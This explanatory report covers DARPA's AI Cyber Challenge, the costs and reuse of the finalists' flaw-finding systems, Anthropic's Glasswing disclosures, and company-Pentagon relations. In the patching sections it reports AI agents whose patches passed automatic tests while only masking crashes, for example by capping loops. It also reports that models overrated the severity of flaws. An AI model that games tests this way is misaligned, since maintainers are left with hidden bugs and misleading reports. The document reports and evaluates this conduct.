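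By August 2025, the teams had also found 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and had written 11 patches, all in Java. The maintainers of systemd independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12 of them. Every team found at least one. The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones that the systems can help maintainers, because the organizers did not choose where they were or how hard they were to find.

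The teams' results varied widely. This table uses figures from Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Its counts of flaws and patches include real flaws, which also earned points.

| Team | Score | Spent in the final | Flaws proved | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 43 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 28 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 34 | 20 of 63 |
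| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 28 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 28 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 41 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had budgeted $29.5 million in prizes for the whole contest.

A maintainer who ran one system should expect less than the combined totals. Even Atlantis proved only 43 flaws, compared with 72 for all seven systems together (54 planted and 18 real).

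Teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final. DARPA presented this rise as technical progress, which probably explains some of it, but the conditions also changed. The final used different projects and flaws, gave teams more freedom in setting up their computers, and came after three unscored rehearsals. The semifinal also accepted a patch only if the system had first proved the flaw itself, while in the final a patch could score without a proof. The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes, but the changed conditions weaken that comparison too.

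### What did each flaw cost?

DARPA announced that the teams spent an average of about $152 per competition task, and compared this with rewards for reporting flaws, which can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost of a "task success", meaning any proof, patch, report assessment or bundle. One flaw could therefore count as four successes for one team, and as 28 across all seven teams.

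The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final. That is about $6,650 for each planted flaw they found and $8,350 for each one they patched. Including the 18 real flaws they found and their 11 patches for real flaws lowers these figures to about $5,000 and $6,650.

These answers are 30 to 55 times higher than $152, mainly because they count each flaw once, however many teams found it. The teams submitted 203 correct proofs for about 72 different flaws, so on average nearly three teams found each flaw. A patch, an assessment and a bundle for the same flaw would each have increased DARPA's number of successes without increasing the number of flaws found.

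Even this does not fully explain the $152. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 submissions, including wrong ones, after leaving out duplicates. DARPA may have included duplicates, as Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. It may instead have divided only the $82,000 that the teams spent on language models, which would give about 540 successes.

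A maintainer would not normally pay seven systems to examine the same code, so one team's spending is a better guide to the price of a patch. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch, Trail of Bits $2,100 and Team Atlanta $3,300. These sums include the cost of finding flaws and of failed attempts, but leave out two years of salaries, the credits that AI companies donated for development, the prizes, and the maintainers' time.

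Comparing the $152 figure with rewards is unfair, because a company usually pays a reward for each new flaw, not for each step in dealing with it. At several thousand dollars per flaw, the systems could still cost less than the largest rewards, but not the smallest.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won by almost 80%, mainly because its system kept working. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. According to Zhang and colleagues, Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth, though both had been competitive until then. Lacrosse's system ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winners while spending only about $1,100 on language models, but a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches left it in sixth place.

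Other failures each affected a single project. Wireshark's 47 harnesses were about 21 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total, which could fill a computer's disk. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried an input once discarded a correct answer. Shadowsocks, a proxy program, had five separate flaws of the same kind in one function, and some systems mistook them for duplicates. Atlantis failed on every Java challenge from Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files.

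Theori would have taken second place from Trail of Bits, by about 227 points to 220, without the accuracy factor. The factor lowered Theori's score by 16 points, which reduced its prize by $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues trace many of Theori's wrong patches to bursts of submissions on one or two challenges. These bursts probably occurred because Theori generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

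Some caution is needed with this account because its authors include members of Team Atlanta, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the contest. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta directed the study, and a gift from the team helped fund it. The authors let all seven teams read drafts, and three confirmed the descriptions of their systems.

The winners had a reason to stress reliability, and Team Atlanta had already written that the contest demanded "extreme engineering reliability". But the contest's records also support the explanation, since they show when each system stopped producing output. If two rivals had stopped working, their final scores reveal little about whether their designs were worse, which makes the victory less impressive as a test of methods.

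Comparing the systems on Java flaws is somewhat fairer, because the organizers released almost all of these flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori earned the most points for finding Java flaws, and Team Atlanta for patching them. This suggests that Theori's emphasis on language models worked well for finding flaws, although Theori also benefited from the failure of Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, on Apache POI.

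### How much did the language models add?

To estimate how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges. They gave it 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours, and repeated the test three times. Without help from a language model, it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). Inputs to the Java programs often had to follow complicated formats, and many of the Java flaws made a program run forever or use up its memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

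The fuzzer had an advantage over the contestants because the researchers ran it only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw, and because it didn't have to divide its time among dozens of challenges. Even so, the contest was easier than DARPA's percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

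The contestants found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges about a recent code change, where a model could read the change and work out an input that would exploit the flaw. For some of the other flaws, the input had to match a pattern, use a special text encoding or follow the rules of a network protocol.

Language models are the most likely explanation for these extra finds, although the researchers did not test the systems without them. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used little beyond basic fuzzing and language models, yet all three found several flaws that the fuzzer could not. Two teams used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards a chosen part of the code, but in the recent-change challenges neither found a flaw that teams without it had missed.

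Neither the fuzzer nor any contestant found the remaining seven flaws. Two were in curl, a tool for transferring data. Triggering them required an input encrypted or encoded in several steps, and a small mistake by a language model in any one step would ruin the result. Most of the others were in PDFBox, where several flaws made the program run forever. The resulting time-outs looked almost identical, and a flaw that was easy to trigger kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the others.

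### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a language model could patch each flaw once it had been found. They gave the crashing inputs to two patching programs that both used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta, and the other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent. Automatic checks built the patched software, ran the crashing input and ran the project's tests. Reviewers then read every patch that passed.

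| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Correct after human review | Wrong after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 | 26 (46%) |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 | 20 (38%) |

Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. When a program could loop forever, for example, an agent might stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds and leave the faulty logic in place. Other wrong patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another changed where links pointed when a program unpacked an archive. The projects' own tests did not cover these cases.

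The best contestants did better. The organizers rejected 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' after testing them against the inputs from all the teams. Shellphish had no patches rejected, but submitted only 11. Before submitting a patch, its system fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes to check whether the flaw was gone, and used a language model to judge whether the patch was superficial.

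Reviewing AI-written patches can cost far more than generating them. Claude Code's patches for all 63 flaws cost about $120 in model fees, or less than $4 for each correct one, but a specialist spent a week checking them. A volunteer maintainer who receives such patches would have to do similar work or risk publishing changes that break something else without anyone noticing.

The contestants mainly used models released between May 2024 and May 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Newer models are far better, so the contest's success rates are a poor guide to what AI can find or repair at the end of 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in 2026, as one sign of how quickly the models improved. They expect stronger models to make cyber reasoning systems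 simpler, but still recommend combining the models with conventional tools, because a model can report a flaw that does not exist or give different answers to the same question.

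## What happened to the challenge's tools after the contest?

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems as open-source software. DARPA then offered the teams money to use the systems on real programs and introduced the teams to operators of essential services. The tools have since found flaws in widely used software. But few organizations outside the original teams run them, and maintainers cannot repair flaws as fast as AI systems report them.

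### A prize for work on real projects

After announcing the winners in August 2025, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total.

DARPA tied the money to teams' work with maintainers. It reviewed each team's proposal to examine particular open-source packages, then tracked how the team dealt with those packages' maintainers. During the contest, teams only needed a program to score their work well, but now they had to persuade maintainers who might have other priorities or disagree that a problem was serious.

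By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000, or 59% of the money on offer. That is exactly $10,000 per flaw, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of $10,000 per project, because thirty-odd projects would then have earned little more than $300,000. Either several teams were paid for the same projects, or the limit applied to each flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports how many flaws the teams found but not how many of them maintainers fixed.

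The teams continued their work after the funding ended. Team Atlanta found flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts many small devices, and 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers disable equipment used in essential services. The teams had to change their systems for this work because maintainers need reports in plain language, while the contest's scoring program required only data in the right format.

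Theori turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, and sells security tests to businesses. Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source packages, and its research director, Trent Brunson, said that selling its system, Buttercup, would "fundamentally" change the company.

### Why free software was hard to reuse

Anyone may download the seven systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven and found three barriers to running them. The researchers work at Georgia Tech and Microsoft and include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta.

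The teams had duplicated each other's infrastructure. Five of the seven used the same program, LiteLLM, to pass requests to language models, yet every team wrote its own code to track and limit spending on the models. When an AI company changes how programs connect to its models, each team has to update its own code.

The systems also depended on the contest's Azure cloud environment, which no longer exists. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage there, so a maintainer with one ordinary computer cannot start it.

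The third barrier is that the systems are hard to take apart. If Atlantis has the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patching program, a researcher who wants to combine them has to rebuild one of them inside the other system. This also makes it hard to tell which technique produced a result.

Chin and colleagues conclude that all seven systems were still "largely unusable" outside their original teams more than six months after the contest. Their own evidence suggests this is too sweeping. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had released standalone versions by then, and Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally.

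The researchers built a framework, also called OSS-CRS, to remove the barriers. It works in three steps:

1. It builds the cyber reasoning system's own tools, which the user can then keep for later projects.
2. It compiles the software that the user wants to examine.
3. It runs the analysis with a fixed number of processor cores, a fixed amount of memory and a limit in dollars on language model fees. Once a system reaches the limit, the framework refuses its further requests to the models.

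The framework can run several systems side by side and let them exchange files through a shared folder, so one can find a crash and another can try to patch it. It accepts any of the more than 1,000 projects already set up for Google's OSS-Fuzz. For software without a harness, someone still has to write one.

The researchers adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts, spending between one and just over four working days on each, and tried them on eight projects ranging from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Everything ran on a single machine, with 16 processor cores for finding flaws and a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 in language model fees per run. The system found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them of high severity. With one run per project, the model fees came to at most $400, or $40 per flaw, not counting the machine or the researchers' time.

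This is good evidence that at least one of the contest's systems can work without the contest's cloud. It is weaker evidence for the value of Atlantis's more elaborate methods, because the results include no comparison with an ordinary fuzzer on the same code. The researchers also read every patch themselves before sending it to maintainers. When they wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten flaws, confirmed a fourth, and not yet replied about the other six.

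### Operators of essential services

DARPA also wanted hospitals, utilities and their suppliers to use the tools. It briefed several sector coordinating councils, through which companies in one industry discuss security with the government, and introduced the teams to individual operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that these introductions had "varying degrees of success". Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators.

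Some operators did not understand how an AI system would work with their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were good enough. Still others wanted to take part but could not get the necessary permissions, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far.

Some of this caution is sensible. Operators often run customized machines on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install. A water company that learns of 50 flaws in its pump controllers gains little if it cannot stop the pumps to repair them. Andrew Carney, DARPA's program manager, said that when he talks with operators, he spends much of the time on the systems' ability to check their own patches. He is probably right to emphasize this, but a check on a cloud server does not show how a patch will behave on a twenty-year-old controller.

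The most successful project so far is in medicine. Trail of Bits works with the Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, said the project had fixed many flaws with the help of healthcare providers and suppliers, though he gave no number. The contest's systems read source code, but the software inside a medical device usually comes as binary code, the raw instructions for its processor. Language models interpret binary code poorly because it looks nothing like ordinary language. Trail of Bits therefore built an entirely new system for the project, so the contest contributed more through the training and contacts it provided than through Buttercup itself.

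Operators can also benefit without signing anything, because manufacturers build open-source packages into their devices. A repair to U-Boot could make every device that uses it safer, once the manufacturer issues an update and the operator installs it.

DARPA itself became a customer in September 2026, when it selected Xint.io, Theori's commercial arm, to examine messaging apps used throughout the Department of War, according to the company's press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). The work covers apps written inside the department as well as open-source and commercial ones, and Xint will analyze binary code where it has no source code.

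As part of its bid, Xint scanned the Android version of the encrypted messaging app Signal for one hour and found three flaws that could crash it. Signal's developers fixed them in version 8.11. The press release describes only crashes, so the scan did not show that an attacker could read anyone's messages. The release gives no value for the award, so it cannot be compared with the $200,000 a finalist could earn from the follow-on prize.

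### How do the tools compare with Project Glasswing?

Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The company gave a small group of organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects for flaws.

The finalists say their tools are far cheaper. Brunson told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude without realizing it and find only minor flaws. The article calls the finalists' services "similarly effective", but it cites no test, and the people it quotes sell or promote competing tools. Chin and colleagues were still developing a benchmark for comparing cyber reasoning systems. Their $50 runs show that a cheap search can find real flaws, but not how many more Mythos Preview would have found in the same code.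 A fair test would run both on the same projects with the same budget and count the flaws that maintainers accept as real.

The comparison is also less clear-cut because running the finalists' systems means paying for commercial models too. The runs with Atlantis used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Any saving must therefore come from querying the models less, using cheaper models or leaving more of the work to conventional tools. For an open-source project, someone else may also cover some of the cost. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help to secure such projects, after $4 million in donations.

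The two approaches differ most in who may use them. Anyone, including an attacker, can use the finalists' published code. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to keep its hacking abilities away from attackers, and widened access in stages. Since August 2026, its business customers have been able to scan their own code with the successor model, Claude Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security workers and created three levels of access. These limits reduce misuse but leave Anthropic to decide who gets the strongest tools.

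### What the Glasswing ledger shows

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Of 37,966 findings, only 7,349 were in the ledger on 2 November 2026. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of those as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Maintainers had fixed 217 of the remaining 5,276 and received reports of another 4,866. Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

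The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but this percentage makes the project look worse than it is. The findings include every crash or suspected flaw that the models produced, counted before anyone checked them. Maintainers had never heard of most of them and so could not have fixed them.

Anthropic (2026) also counts 629 repairs on its dashboard for the same date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this number covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, and that 217 of these flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger. By the larger count, maintainers had repaired 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

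The figures for May show how the backlog has grown. Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The May figure for candidates comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
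| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of repairs by about three a day. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired rose from 6% to 12%, but the number awaiting repair tripled. Many of the reports were only weeks old in November, so the share repaired may keep rising. Some reports will also turn out to be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them.

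The ledger doesn't include fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Companies like this can pay people to handle a sudden increase in reports, but most open-source projects cannot.

VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic by 9 November and found that attackers had used only two of them. It sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the project aims to fix flaws before attackers learn about them, so the low number could also mean that the project is working.

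### Maintainers and the flood of reports

An AI system can write a report of a software flaw in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to check it. Chin and colleagues recount that the curl project stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws in its data-transfer tool after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings. Rewards make this problem worse because they give people who can produce reports with almost no effort a reason to send hundreds and hope that one is right.

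Better models have not solved curl's problem. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview to one low-severity flaw, according to Cornelißen. By November Anthropic had sent curl 45 more reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. At two hours each, checking all 45 would take one person more than two working weeks.

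These results look very different from Anthropic's figure of 94.2% genuine findings. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed. It also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. A security firm can therefore count a finding as genuine even when a maintainer considers it a waste of time. One project cannot show how common this is, but maintainers also disagree with Claude about severity. Cornelißen mentions an evaluation, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

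In October 2026 Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. The company had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted everything at once. In November it lowered its count of direct reports because many duplicated its own findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where anyone can help check them. This spares the project some confidential work, but attackers can read the reports too.

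A report of a security flaw should be much less of a burden on maintainers if it comes with a working patch. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a set of video tools, complained that Google had sent them valid reports without patches, and called the reports "CVE slop" (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws). DARPA's contest gave most of its points for patches, so the systems built for it address this complaint directly.

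However, a bad patch can take up more of a maintainer's time than a report with no patch. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few patches met this standard. The models often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. The sample was small and difficult, and the researchers did not test the finalists' systems. But the mistakes resemble those that reviewers found in patches for the contest's planted flaws, even though these models were newer than the ones used in the contest.

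### Gold Eagle

The White House has tried to bring some order to the reports by creating Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for software flaws, under Executive Order 14409, according to a law firm's briefing, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury Department launched Gold Eagle's reporting tool in August 2026. The tool is meant to recognize duplicate reports and help people confirm that a flaw is real, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

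If three companies scan the same compression library with different models and find the same flaw, then without a clearinghouse the library's maintainer receives three reports in three formats and has to work out that they describe one problem. A good clearinghouse would send the maintainer a single report that somebody has already checked. Luta Security, whose founder helped write the international standards for handling such reports, argues that this could turn "AI noise" into something defenders can use. Anthropic's ledger contains 1,654 duplicates from one company alone, which suggests that the need is real.

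There is little evidence of results so far. The White House said in August that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and sort reports "from across industries and sectors". SecurityWeek pointed out that it did not name the companies taking part, the AI models in use or the way Gold Eagle ranks flaws. Repairing flaws is also harder than receiving reports, and the White House did not say how many flaws anyone had repaired. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but accepted that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to repair first.

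Gold Eagle also depends on companies choosing to share what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former head of information security at the US immigration service, called this one of its biggest challenges. Companies have some reason to hesitate, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it. Even if every company took part, someone would still have to write, test and release each repair, and for much open-source software that person is a volunteer.

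## How do large technology companies work with DARPA, and what does each side gain?

Large technology companies work with DARPA and the rest of the Pentagon by donating models and expertise, doing research that DARPA pays for, advising DARPA on what to study, and selling products to the armed forces. In 2026, a dispute over one company's sales to the military also threatened its other government work.

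### Four roles

| Role | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who owns the results | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | The company | DARPA | The researchers who receive the gift, under DARPA's rules | The company stops giving, or researchers use another model |
| Paid performer | DARPA, sometimes with a share from the company | DARPA sets the problem and the company proposes a method | Usually the company, while the government may use the results | DARPA stops the money after a phase, or the company declines the next one |
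| Adviser | Usually the company, in staff time | DARPA, after hearing the company | DARPA publishes the agenda, and other people do the research | Either side ends the conversation |
| Commercial supplier | The military office that buys the product | The military user, within the contract's terms | The company keeps its model | Either side ends the contract, and the military has to find a replacement |

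DARPA pays Intel to work on TRACTOR, as it paid IBM and Google to work on GARD. It also pays large companies for work outside AI security. In October 2026 it moved IBM and three smaller companies into the last stage of a programme that tests whether their designs could lead to practical quantum computers, according to *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to Quantum Benchmarking Initiative’s Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026).

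Eight frontier AI companies acted as advisers at a January 2026 workshop for AI Forge. DARPA reports that they and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. Advisers earn nothing directly from such a meeting, but they help decide where public money goes.

DARPA is usually not the customer when a company sells AI to the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's contract was meant to run for two years and was worth up to $200 million, according to a ruling in a later lawsuit (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The Pentagon could spend far less than that maximum.

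The same company can play several roles. Google has been a donor, a performer and a supplier.

### Gifts to the AI Cyber Challenge

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge a total of $350,000 in credits for using its models. Each of the seven teams received $50,000 in credits from each company to spend on developing its system before the final. The three companies also provided technical support. Microsoft gave credits for its Azure cloud for the semifinal. DARPA says Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, also advised the organizers and the teams.

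Some press reports overstated the gifts. Axios wrote that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave more than $1 million in credits. The three gifts of $350,000 for the final add up to $1.05 million, so a reporter may have mistaken the total for each company's share. The companies had also given $5,000 per team for the semifinal, but even if all 42 teams that entered the contest received this, it would add $210,000 per company, for a total of $560,000 each. CyberScoop reported the correct $350,000 but included Microsoft among the companies that gave it. An earlier DARPA statement put Microsoft's credits at $5,000 per team, for the semifinal only.

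Taxpayers paid for far more of the contest than the donors did. DARPA and its partner ARPA-H awarded $14 million after the semifinal and $8.5 million after the final, so the three gifts were worth about 5% of the prize money. Each finalist received $150,000 in donated credits and had already won $2 million, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). The teams could have bought the same credits with less than a tenth of their winnings.

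The gifts may still have improved the results. All seven systems together used $82,000 of language model services in the final, or less than $12,000 each, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. At that rate, the donated credits would have paid for about a dozen full rehearsals per team, though a complete run would have cost somewhat more because several systems stopped early. Reliability largely decided the ranking, and a team spending its own money might have rehearsed less.

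The credits probably cost the donors less than their face value, because a company that sells its models at a profit can run them for less than it charges. The technical support is harder to price and could have been worth more than the credits.

In return, the companies got publicity. DARPA put Anthropic's chief information security officer and a manager of OpenAI's security products on the programme for its stage at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2025. DARPA's exhibit there a year earlier had drawn more than 12,500 visits, by the agency's count. The companies may also use the finalists' systems, but only on the same terms as anyone else, because the teams published them as open-source software.

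### What DARPA gains from working with companies

The contestants used models that anyone could buy, so DARPA could have paid for them. The fact that it cannot afford to build its own frontier models is therefore a weak reason, by itself, to seek donations.

Good relations between agencies and a company matter more when the company withholds a model from release. According to the court's account, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. An agency without such contacts would be studying weaker models than the ones most likely to surprise it.

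Donations can also be quick. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and language models improve a great deal in that time. The AI Cyber Challenge used public code, so a university team could use donated credits without this sort of clearance.

Universities offer research in return. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that companies build "massive, high-capability models and compute" while universities do deep, foundational research. A professor may have a promising idea about how large models fail but no such model to test it on, while a company with the model may not have anyone free to pursue the idea.

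Both sides also benefit from safer open-source code, because they depend on many of the same libraries. This self-interest makes the companies' help more dependable than charity. They probably did not pay for more of the contest because their competitors benefit equally from every repair, so each company would rather somebody else paid. Public funding is a sensible way to deal with that problem.

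### Do companies gain too much influence?

A company that helps to write a research agenda can steer public money towards problems it would otherwise pay to solve. According to DARPA, the three areas of the AI Forge agenda are interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model in check even if it does not behave as intended) and robustness against attack. Companies need progress in all three to sell their products. They could also keep topics that go against their interests off the agenda, such as cheap ways for the military to manage without these companies.

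DARPA has some protection against companies shaping the agenda in their own interest. Officials from more than fifteen agencies also had to agree to the list of problems, and universities will lead the research. DARPA plans to update the agenda every six months, which gives it a regular chance to drop topics that mainly serve the companies. But DARPA names only companies and government bodies as workshop participants. Universities had until 22 June to answer a request for information about the programme, months after the workshop participants had agreed on the problems. To measure the companies' influence, an outsider would have to compare the agenda with a draft from before the workshop.

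The donors to the AI Cyber Challenge are less of a concern because the organizers chose the software, planted the flaws and wrote the scoring rules, and each team decided which models to use. If OpenAI's model did badly at patching, a team could switch to Anthropic's.

The gifts may also have been cheap advertising. For credits worth about 1.6% of the prize money, each company could appear as DARPA's partner in a popular cause, and press errors made its gift look three times as large. The companies may also have hoped for later sales. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes an Energy Department programme to which companies contribute in the hope of future revenue. Military sales are certainly a much bigger reward, since the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 contract was about 570 times its gift to the challenge.

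However, there is no good evidence that the donations helped companies win contracts. xAI won one in July 2025 without having donated, and the Pentagon was angry with Anthropic the next year even though it had donated. Cheap publicity for the companies does the public little harm if DARPA sets the terms and reports the amounts accurately, as it did here.

### Staff and customers who object to military work

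In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, a few months before signing its new Pentagon contract.

Research on defending software should be easier for such employees to accept. An engineer who refuses to help aim a drone may be happy to repair a hospital's software, especially if anyone can inspect the result. But a tool that finds flaws can also help an attacker, and DARPA's mission includes surprising other countries with new technology. Commercial terms can also allow attacks. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for its military customers permitted offensive cyber operations.

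The reaction to the 2026 dispute suggests that some employees and customers still care what limits companies set on military use of their AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude ranked first in downloads in Apple's US app store during the standoff. The downloads are weak evidence, because weeks of headlines can attract customers with no opinion about military AI. Neither the brief nor the downloads concerned DARPA's research, so companies probably face this objection mainly when they supply the armed forces directly.

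### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it to analyse foreign intelligence, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

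Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the law already restricted the disputed uses and that Anthropic had to trust the military at some point. He later said that, at a meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product.

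This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Instead, on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

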